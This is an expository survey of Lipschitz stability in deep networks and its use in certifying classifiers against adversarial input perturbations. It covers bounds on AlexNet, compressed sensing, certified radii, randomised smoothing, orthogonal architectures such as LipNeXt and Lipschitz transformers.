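# Stability of deep networks as a route to robustness: margins, compressed sensing and metric learning

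## What stability means for a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples. The network is stable when a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. Engineers want stability because real inputs carry noise, and because an attacker may choose the noise. Theorists have also linked stability to generalisation, which is how well a network's performance on its training data carries over to new data. They have linked it to compressed sensing, where one reconstructs a signal from few measurements, and to metric learning, where one looks for a distance under which similar objects lie close together. Each link rests on a different inequality, although people in all these fields use the word "stability".

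### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

In image classification, the standard case, the input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

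A classifier has two parts, a continuous map from inputs to scores and a rule that picks the largest score. Only the scores can be stable in the strict sense. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label jumps whenever the input crosses a boundary between classes, so a classifier that outputs more than one label cannot be stable as a map from inputs to labels. Inferring a stable label from stable scores also requires the score gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

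An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term; Battista Biggio and colleagues had independently shown that an attacker can evade a trained classifier this way. Szegedy's group took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An exact search is too hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser, which succeeded on every sample they tried in every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012 that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The average distortion for AlexNet, over 64 examples, was about 0.65 per cent of the pixel range.

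Random noise is far less harmful than distortions optimised to cause errors. On handwritten digits, optimised distortions of about 6 per cent of the pixel range reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right. A guarantee has to cover the worst disturbance, because a network can tolerate typical ones very well and still fail on that one.

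### Measuring sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a map $F$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, with distances in the ordinary Euclidean sense. If $L=3$, a shift of the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.03, wherever one starts and in whatever direction one goes.

The Jacobian at a point is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and it describes how the network behaves very close to that point. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which equals its largest singular value. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) explains that the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over all inputs, except for a negligible set of points where no derivative exists,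 such as the kinks of the ReLU. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so in practice one uses an upper bound.

The easiest upper bound to compute on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its layers. If one map stretches distances by at most a factor of $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, applying both stretches them by at most $L_1L_2$, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A layer's matrix stretches distances by at most its spectral norm. The ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, never move two points further apart, so each contributes a factor of 1.

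Szegedy and colleagues computed these norms for AlexNet. The five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, had norms of 20, 10, 7, 7.3 and 11, and the three fully connected layers after them had 3.12, 4 and 4. They did not print the product. Balan (2023), in *AI Pictures at a Mathematical Exhibition*, a lecture series, multiplied the figures and got 5,612,006. (A later revision of the 2013 paper has 2.75 for the first layer and 7.5 for the fourth, which brings the product down to about 0.79 million.)

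### What a bound of 5.6 million does and does not show

The figure is almost useless as a guarantee. It ensures that the scores move by no more than 1 only if the input changes by less than about 0.0000002, which is far less than one step in the brightness of a single pixel. The figure also does not measure AlexNet's fragility, because it is an upper bound and the true constant may lie anywhere below it.

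The true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product of the layers' norms. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product of the norms is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the Lipschitz constant is 0. The paper also shows that any ReLU network can be rewritten to make the product as large as one likes, by dividing the weights that enter a neuron by some factor and multiplying the weights that leave it by the same factor. This doesn't change the network's outputs, so its Lipschitz constant stays the same.

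In trained networks, the product is too large mainly because the directions that successive layers stretch most don't line up. It is exact only if, at every layer, the most-stretched direction comes out of the ReLU as the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux worked out an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then preserves only about $1/\pi$ of the stretch, so with five matrices, and four activation layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of roughly $\pi^4$, or nearly 100.

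Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the slack on the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product of the norms was about 2,510. They also computed the Jacobian at 500 ImageNet photographs, and the largest spectral norm they found was 1.44. Because this was only a sample, the true constant lies between 1.44 and 2,510. In a separate experiment they drew a million random pairs of photographs and divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs. The largest ratio was 0.0073, nearly 200 times smaller than 1.44. Their explanation is that the steepest direction differs from one photograph to the next and that the steepness persists only over distances much shorter than the distance between two photographs. Ratios between natural images are therefore a poor estimate of the worst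 case.

In the same study, a relative change of about one per cent along the steepest direction was enough to change the network's label for each of 50 photographs. So a local sensitivity near 1 does not rule out adversarial examples. Nor does a bound of 5.6 million prove that they exist; the proof came from finding them by search. In the later revision of their paper, Szegedy and colleagues state that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds do not imply them. "Small" must mean small relative to the score gap, because dividing all scores by a million also divides the Lipschitz constant by a million but leaves every label unchanged.

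The product is not always this loose. Kuang and colleagues report 26.78 for a small digit classifier, against 17.88 from a much slower method based on semidefinite programming, and they argue that the product can be useful for a network trained from the start to keep it low. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, derive bounds that hold only near a given input. For AlexNet and the larger VGG-16, these are tighter than the global bounds, which hold for all inputs.

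### Covering numbers

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a map can stretch the distance between two points. Arguments about learning also require a measure of how much space the data occupy, and the covering number provides one. The covering number $N(K,\varepsilon)$ of a set $K$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover $K$.

The number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the data grows very fast with the data's dimension. *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2014) uses the estimate $M(1+2/\varepsilon)^k$ for data that consist of $M$ clusters of dimension $k$ inside a ball of radius 1. With one cluster and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 441 balls in two dimensions and about 17 trillion in ten. The exponent $k$ is the dimension of the data, not the number of pixels, which is why theorists care whether natural images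 fill only a low-dimensional set.

A map's Lipschitz constant relates the covering numbers of its inputs and outputs. A map with constant $L$ sends a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ into a ball of radius $L\varepsilon$, so if 441 balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the inputs, 441 balls of radius $L\varepsilon$ cover the outputs.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the problem of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. The signal is a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, and each of the $m$ measurements is a weighted sum of these entries plus some noise. Together the measurements form the vector $y=Ax+e$, where $A$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and $e$ is the noise. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, infinitely many signals fit the same measurements, but recovery becomes possible if the signal is sparse, meaning that at most $s$ of its entries are nonzero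 and $s$ is much smaller than $n$. Few signals are sparse in their original coordinates, but many are nearly sparse after a change of coordinates. A photograph, for example, has a few large wavelet coefficients and many negligible ones.

The standard condition on the measurements is the restricted isometry property. A matrix $A$ has it, for sparsity $s$ and a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1, if

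$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|x\|^2$$

for every vector $x$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. The measurements then nearly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors. They cannot do so for all vectors, since with $m<n$ some nonzero vectors have measurements equal to zero. Recovery depends on the left-hand inequality. Two $s$-sparse signals differ by a vector with at most $2s$ nonzero entries, so if the property holds for sparsity $2s$, two different signals can never give the same noiseless record, and two signals far apart can never give nearly the same one. Random matrices with independent Gaussian entries have the property with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $s\log(n/s)$, which can be far below $n$.

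### Four properties with one name

The Lipschitz inequality sets an upper bound on how much a network can expand the distance between two inputs. This bound is useful against adversarial examples because it limits how far a small change to the input can move the scores. It does not limit contraction, so a network that satisfies it can map very different inputs arbitrarily close together.

A two-sided bound on distances adds a floor:

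$$a\,\|x-x'\| \le \|F(x)-F(x')\| \le b\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad a>0.$$

Balan calls such maps bi-Lipschitz, the standard mathematical term. The restricted isometry property is a bound of this type for a linear map, and it holds only on sparse vectors. Restricting the bound to a set matters throughout this subject, because a network that merges some inputs may still keep apart all the inputs that occur in practice.

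Stable recovery of the input involves a second map, a decoder $G$ that takes the output with some noise $e$ and returns an estimate of the input. Recovery is stable if $\|G(F(x)+e)-x\| \le C\,\|e\|$ for some constant $C$, for every input in the set of interest and every $e$. Up to a change of constant, this condition is equivalent to the floor of the two-sided bound. To see why, suppose a stable decoder exists and let $e=F(x')-F(x)$. The decoder then receives $F(x')$ and must return $x'$, because the inequality allows no error on a noiseless output. The inequality becomes $\|x'-x\|\le C\,\|F(x')-F(x)\|$, which is a floor with $a=1/C$. Conversely, given a floor $a$, a decoder can choose the input whose output is nearest to the observed one, and its error is at most $2\|e\|/a$, though a computer may not be able to carry out that search in reasonable time. The argument doesn't use the ceiling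 $b$, so a map can allow excellent recovery and still have an enormous Lipschitz constant.

In learning theory, algorithmic robustness is a property of a training procedure and its data. The procedure is robust if the space of labelled examples can be divided into finitely many regions so that the trained network's loss (the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer) on any new example is close to its loss on any training example in the same region. Bounded expansion and a finite covering number are together sufficient for this. A covering divides the inputs of each class into cells of diameter at most $2\varepsilon$, and if the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ as a function of the input, it varies by at most $2L\varepsilon$ within a cell. However, robustness in this sense does not imply bounded expansion. A lookup table that stores one answer per cell is perfectly robust, because its loss is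 constant within each cell for examples of one class. But it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the boundary between cells with different answers, where two inputs can be arbitrarily close.

### A map that is stable in one direction

The linear map $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.1)$ multiplies the first coordinate of a point in the plane by 3 and the second by 0.1. Its Jacobian is the same matrix everywhere, with singular values 3 and 0.1. The larger is the Lipschitz constant, so the map amplifies input noise by at most a factor of 3, which most people would call well behaved.

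The inverse of this map divides the first coordinate by 3 and multiplies the second by 10. The map sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 0.1)$, but if the second coordinate of the output has an error of 0.05, the inverse returns $(1, 1.5)$. Recovery can therefore amplify noise up to 10 times. Rescaling the map does not help, because the ratio of its two singular values stays at 30. Dividing the map by 3, for example, lowers the Lipschitz constant to 1 but raises the amplification of the inverse to 30.

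Whether this is a defect depends on the task. If two classes differ only in the second coordinate, say at $+1$ and $-1$, the map shrinks the distance between them from 2 to 0.2, so noise added afterwards can be a tenth as large and still confuse them. If the classes differ only in the first coordinate, the second is a nuisance, like the lighting in a photograph, and a good classifier should suppress it. Real networks also scale some directions far more than others. For the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the first version of the 2013 paper gives a largest singular value of 7.3 and a smallest of 0.00005, so inverting the linear part of that layer could amplify noise 20,000 times.

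The constant map, which gives the same scores for every input, is the extreme case. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so no perturbation can change its label. It is also algorithmically robust, with one region per class and no variation in the loss, and it generalises well in the technical sense that its error on new data is close to its error on the training data. But with ten equally common classes, both errors are about 90%, and the output carries no information about the input. An upper bound on expansion is therefore useful only if something else forces the network to keep the classes apart.

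### How the strands met

The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, was an early deep network with provable stability. Its filters are wavelets fixed in advance, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, as Zou and colleagues note. In an example from Balan's lectures, the layer-by-layer method gives an upper bound of only about 6.3 for such a network, so finding the exact value took a finer argument. Mallat also wanted stability to deformations. If one warps an image slightly, moving each pixel by a small amount that varies smoothly across the picture, the output should change in proportion to the strength of the warp. A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not guarantee this by itself, because a tiny warp can move a finely textured image a large Euclidean distance from the original.

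Giryes and colleagues brought compressed sensing into the subject in 2014 with a short note. They argue that layers with random weights nearly preserve the distances within the data and that one can recover a layer's input from its output. Three years later Giryes co-wrote a review, *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Vidal, Bruna and colleagues, 2017), that covers distance preservation, recovery and generalisation together. Vidal and colleagues suggest that deep networks may generalise from few examples because they approximately preserve distances between points of the same class and increase the separation between classes. They also relate the generalisation error to the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and through the margin to the spectral norm of the Jacobian and the covering number of the data.

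The case for stability as a route to robustness relies on both upper and lower bounds. The margin argument applies to trained networks and needs an upper bound on how much the network expands distances between inputs. The recovery argument needs a lower bound, and its proofs concern networks with random weights.

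## From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius, and what it costs

A bound on how much a network expands distances, combined with the score gap, gives a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the input margin. No change to the input smaller than this radius can alter the label.

### The certificate

Let $F$ map inputs to scores with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, and let $\Delta$ be the score gap at an input $x$ whose winning class is $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of scores by $v=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, and the length of $v$ is at most $L\|\delta\|$. Another class $j$ can overtake $y$ only if $v_j-v_y$ is at least $\Delta$. This difference is the inner product of $v$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $j$, $-1$ in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

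$$v_j-v_y \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|v\| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

If $\|\delta\|<\Delta/(\sqrt2\,L)$, the right-hand side is smaller than $\Delta$ and $y$ keeps the highest score. The certified radius is therefore $\Delta/(\sqrt2\,L)$. The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which the score of $y$ falls by as much as another class's score rises. Once $L$ is known, computing a certificate requires one pass through the network and one division.

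A common refinement replaces $\sqrt2\,L$ with a separate constant for each pair of classes, the fastest rate at which the gap between their scores can change. Murray (2026) certifies networks this way in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Since each pair's constant is at most $\sqrt2\,L$, the refined radius is at least as large as the original.

The radius depends on $\Delta$ and $L$ only through their ratio, so rescaling all the scores does not change it. Dividing the scores of any network with a finite constant $L$ by $L$ makes the network 1-Lipschitz (its constant is at most 1) but no more robust. A large gap is also uninformative by itself, since with AlexNet's Lipschitz bound of 5.6 million, a gap of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.0000013.

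Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, gives the winning class a lead of 10.2 over the runner-up, but that lead disappears within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image, more than three times that distance. By the formula, this radius requires a lead of only 0.34, about one thirtieth of the ResNet's. The ResNet's lead falls on average by about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 103.

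Even the exact $L$ usually gives too small a radius. The proof treats every shift of the scores up to length $L\|\delta\|$ as possible, but the network may be unable to produce the one that would change the label. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) accept a smaller radius in exchange for speed. They certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene, taking under a tenth of a second for a 1024 by 1024 image. With two classes, the certificate is exact if the difference between the scores equals the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe attempts to train such "signed distance" classifiers.

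### Better bounds for a network that already exists

The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound mainly because successive layers stretch different directions most. Any global bound is also weakened by having to hold for inputs very different from the one being certified. Within a small ball around a particular image, many ReLU units never switch. The input to such a unit either stays positive, so the unit passes it on unchanged, or stays negative, so the unit outputs zero. A local estimate uses this to rule out combinations of active and inactive units that the global bound must allow.

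*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) turns the idea into an algorithm. It builds on LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues that uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. LipSDP encodes the limits on each activation function's slope, which for a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and finds the smallest bound it can prove from these limits for all layers jointly. This takes a lot of computation for deep networks, so *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* splits the problem into one small problem per layer. At each layer, it computes the range of every neuron's input over the ball, narrows the possible slopes accordingly, and passes the result to the next layer.

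The Lipschitz bound depends heavily on the size of the ball over which it is computed. For one 30-layer network, the product of norms was about $3\times10^{10}$, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. The tightest version of the algorithm gave a bound of about 940,000 for a ball of radius 1. The bound fell to 0.009 at radius 1/25 and matched the gradient norm at radius 1/3125.

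A local bound is valid only inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and $\Delta/(\sqrt2\,L)$. Because a wide ball makes $L$ large and a narrow one caps the certified radius, Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight balls, with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, around each of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and kept the largest certified radius for each digit. They used a small network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.0020 obtained from the product of norms.

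Most of that gain comes from a bound that is effectively global. At radius 1/2 the bound is 59.96 for all 20 digits, while the product of norms is 236, so the radii are already 3.9 times larger. Fitting the ball to each digit adds a further factor of about 1.6. The certified radii are still small. Under an attack with a budget of 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified radius, the same network misclassified only 4.25% of test digits. The attack's failure on the other digits doesn't prove that they are robust at that distance, but it suggests that much of the gap is due to looseness in the bound.

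Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for an existing classifier without any knowledge of its Lipschitz constant. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, lets the classifier label each noisy copy, and takes the majority vote. The averaging supplies the stability. If $p$ is the share of votes that a class would receive over all possible noise, and $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ changes with the input at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, however erratic the classifier is. The difference between two such quantities changes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, and so, as Brau and colleagues show, the same reasoning as before gives the radius

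$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

for the two leading classes $A$ and $B$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and votes of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. In practice one estimates the shares from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and each prediction takes hundreds or thousands of passes through the network. Massena and colleagues measured their own certificates at about 600 times the speed of smoothing.

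A certificate can also help detect attacks. Suppose an attacker changes the label by moving an input a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The altered input cannot have a certified radius above $\varepsilon$, because the original lies within that distance and has a different label. A system that rejects every input whose certified radius is not above $\varepsilon$ will therefore reject every successful attack of that size, but also clean inputs with small gaps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build such detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network they had to use local estimates that are not guaranteed bounds. The detectors rejected every attack they tried within the budget, and the formal guarantee covered 62 to 82% of these attacks. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ one detector also rejected 93.6%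 of clean images, and 32.2% after the network had trained on attacked images.

### Building the bound into the network

The alternative is to design a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. These matrices have no dominant directions that could be misaligned between layers, so the product of their norms is exact for the linear layers. Brau and colleagues group the methods by whether the designer imposes the constraint in the loss, the layer or the optimiser.

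A penalty in the loss is the simplest. Cissé and colleagues, who introduced Parseval networks in 2017, add the term

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$$

for each weight matrix $W$, where the subscript $F$ denotes the root of the sum of squared entries. For a square matrix the term is zero exactly when $W$ is orthogonal. Gradient descent on this term alone, with a suitable step, turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. During training, however, the classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere at the same time. They end up only close to orthogonal, and one still has to compute a bound afterwards.

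A parameterisation makes the constraint hold at every step. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer multiplies its input by $\Phi(\theta)$, where the map $\Phi$ returns only matrices of norm at most 1. $\Phi$ can divide $\theta$ by its spectral norm, or it can return the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, this exponential is a rotation through an angle set by $\theta$. Training takes more computation because it has to evaluate $\Phi$ and differentiate through it in every layer at every step. Convolutions require still more computation. Several methods transform them to the frequency domain, constrain one matrix per frequency and transform the result back.

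Optimising directly over the orthogonal matrices removes the need for $\Phi$. The weights start out orthogonal. At each step the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies the weight matrix by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, which is orthogonal, so the product is too. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation by using only a few terms of the exponential's power series, which are accurate enough because large networks train with small steps. The small errors add up, so it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

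None of these methods alone makes the radii large. A 1-Lipschitz network trained only to rank the right class first may do so by tiny gaps, in which case its certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. The training loss must therefore reward a gap of at least $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target radius. GloRo, a method that Leino and colleagues published in 2021, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. This class scores highest exactly when the input has no certificate at radius $\varepsilon$, so ordinary training with the extra class included rewards certified answers.

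### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Lipschitz-based certification long had a reputation for failing on large datasets. Most systems used fewer than 32 million parameters, and the gains from larger ones soon levelled off. LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters, in part because it contains no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the input and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one place, between multiplications by orthogonal matrices. Its nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

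Hu and colleagues report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. They trained a separate model for each radius. Of the two earlier networks in the table, BRONet is 1-Lipschitz by construction, while LiResNet is trained with a penalty that keeps an estimate of its Lipschitz constant low. One version of BRONet was also trained on images from a generative model.

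| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

As of late 2026, these appear to be the highest ImageNet figures for certificates that hold with certainty. The progress is clearest at radius 1. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of the BRONet version with extra images, though its clean accuracy is clearly higher. On a subset of 400 classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

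The radii are small. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 150,528 values of a photograph by less than a tenth of a step each. A radius of 1 allows a change of about two thirds of a step in every value. The results are much better on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with extra generated images, reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, with 81.7% certified at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

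### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do not fit this scheme directly. Their central component is attention, which computes a weighted average over all elements of a sequence (tokens) for each token. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights with sum 1, and the scores are inner products between tokens. The difficulty arises because the input enters twice, once in the weights and once in the values they multiply. The softmax itself does not cause it, since Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

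A small example is enough to show this. Take three one-dimensional tokens with values $0$, $t$ and $-t$, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three values equally and its output is 0. Now move it to a small value $h$. Its scores for the other two tokens become $ht$ and $-ht$, the average tilts towards $t$, and the output moves by approximately

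$$\frac{1+2t^2}{3}\,h.$$

For $t=10$ the output moves 67 times as far as the input, and for $t=100$ nearly 6,700 times. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. A constant exists on any bounded set of inputs, but it grows with the square of the tokens' size.

One remedy is to replace the inner product with a negative squared distance. Brau and colleagues report that this makes attention Lipschitz, but with a bound that worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every part of the transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart, including the usual layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's entries and so amplifies without limit as that spread shrinks to zero.

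Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, enforced a bound throughout training by limiting the singular values of the weight matrices. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text correctly. Matching the unconstrained baseline's 39.4% required raising the bound to $10^{264}$. On real text, the model with this larger bound stays very far from the worst case that the bound describes. Its largest internal activation on one large batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But a certificate has to use the bound, and this one is too large for any certificate to be possible in practice.

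There is no sign that Lipschitz transformers are incapable of the task in principle. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) construct transformers that are Lipschitz by design and prove that they can approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz-constrained class. Their guarantees do not depend on the number of tokens. Training such transformers to useful accuracy is a separate problem. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

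### Where the accuracy goes

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy, so the 57.0% of LipNeXt is a heavy price. One possible explanation is that smoothness requires far more parameters than accuracy alone. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Take $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions with partly random labels, and a model with $p$ parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

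$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting the labels at all takes about $n$ parameters, and fitting them with a constant near 1 takes about $nd$.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the noise in $n$ labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions, so one of them will match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula. The proof assumes that the data come from a distribution on which Lipschitz functions concentrate in this way, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. It also assumes that the labels are noisy, that the model's parameters are bounded, and that its output varies smoothly with them.

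The law probably does not explain LipNeXt's loss of accuracy. It assumes data scaled so that typical distances are about 1, whereas two ImageNet photographs are typically about 100 apart when colour values run from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz constant of 1 in those units therefore corresponds to about 100 in the theorem. With 1.28 million images of 150,528 values each, $nd/L^2$ is then roughly 20 million parameters, a hundredth of LipNeXt's total. This estimate is rough because it ignores constants and treats the number of pixel values as the true dimension of the data. Also, a network that does not fit label noise need not do worse on new images.

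Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on four image datasets. The nearest images of different classes were much further apart than twice the usual attack radius, with distance measured as the largest change in any one colour value, so a classifier exists that is accurate on these images and robust at that radius. The result does not show that any training method can find this classifier from the available examples, and Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods and generalisation.

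Louis Béthune and colleagues, in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2022), attribute much of the drop in accuracy to the training loss. They start from the scaling argument that dividing the scores of any Lipschitz network by its constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predicted label, so the constraint alone cannot reduce accuracy. But a loss that requires a wide score gap on every image sacrifices accuracy on hard images near the boundary for larger certified radii on easy ones. The loss's temperature and margin settings control this tradeoff.

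The LipNeXt results support this view. Hu and colleagues trained two 1-Lipschitz models with the same two-billion-parameter architecture. The one trained for radius 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for radius 1 has 41.0%. This 16-point difference comes from the training target. The comparison does not show how much of the remaining accuracy gap to ordinary networks has the same cause, since optimisation may also be harder under the Lipschitz constraint.

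The choice of nonlinearity affects which functions a 1-Lipschitz architecture can represent, a question the scaling argument does not cover. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With ReLUs it can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, but the two layers have norm $\sqrt2$ each, so the product of their norms is 2. Holding both layers to norm 1 would halve the function. In 2019 Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which sorts small groups of coordinates and so preserves the norm of its input. A GroupSort network can compute $|x|$ exactly with layers of norm 1. It maps $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorts the pair in descending order, then subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$.

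Anil and colleagues proved that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded closed set if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For example, the residual layer $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-|x|$ and is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues point out that neither result fully covers classification. The GroupSort theorem applies to distance measured by the largest coordinate and does not transfer directly to Euclidean distance. Universal approximation has so far been proved only for networks with a single output, whereas a classifier has one per class.

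More data is the most dependable remedy so far, but large gains require much more of it. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 points at 36/255 and by more than 11 at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert, who found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%. The relation is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires doubling the data again.

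### Stable answers can be wrong, and so can certifiers

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently classifies a lorry as a ship, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every image within the certified radius as a ship. Certified robust accuracy excludes such errors because it counts only correct predictions, but computing it requires the true labels. In deployment these labels are unknown, so users cannot tell a certified error from a certified correct prediction. No current method can certify correctness, because that would require the true label of each new input.

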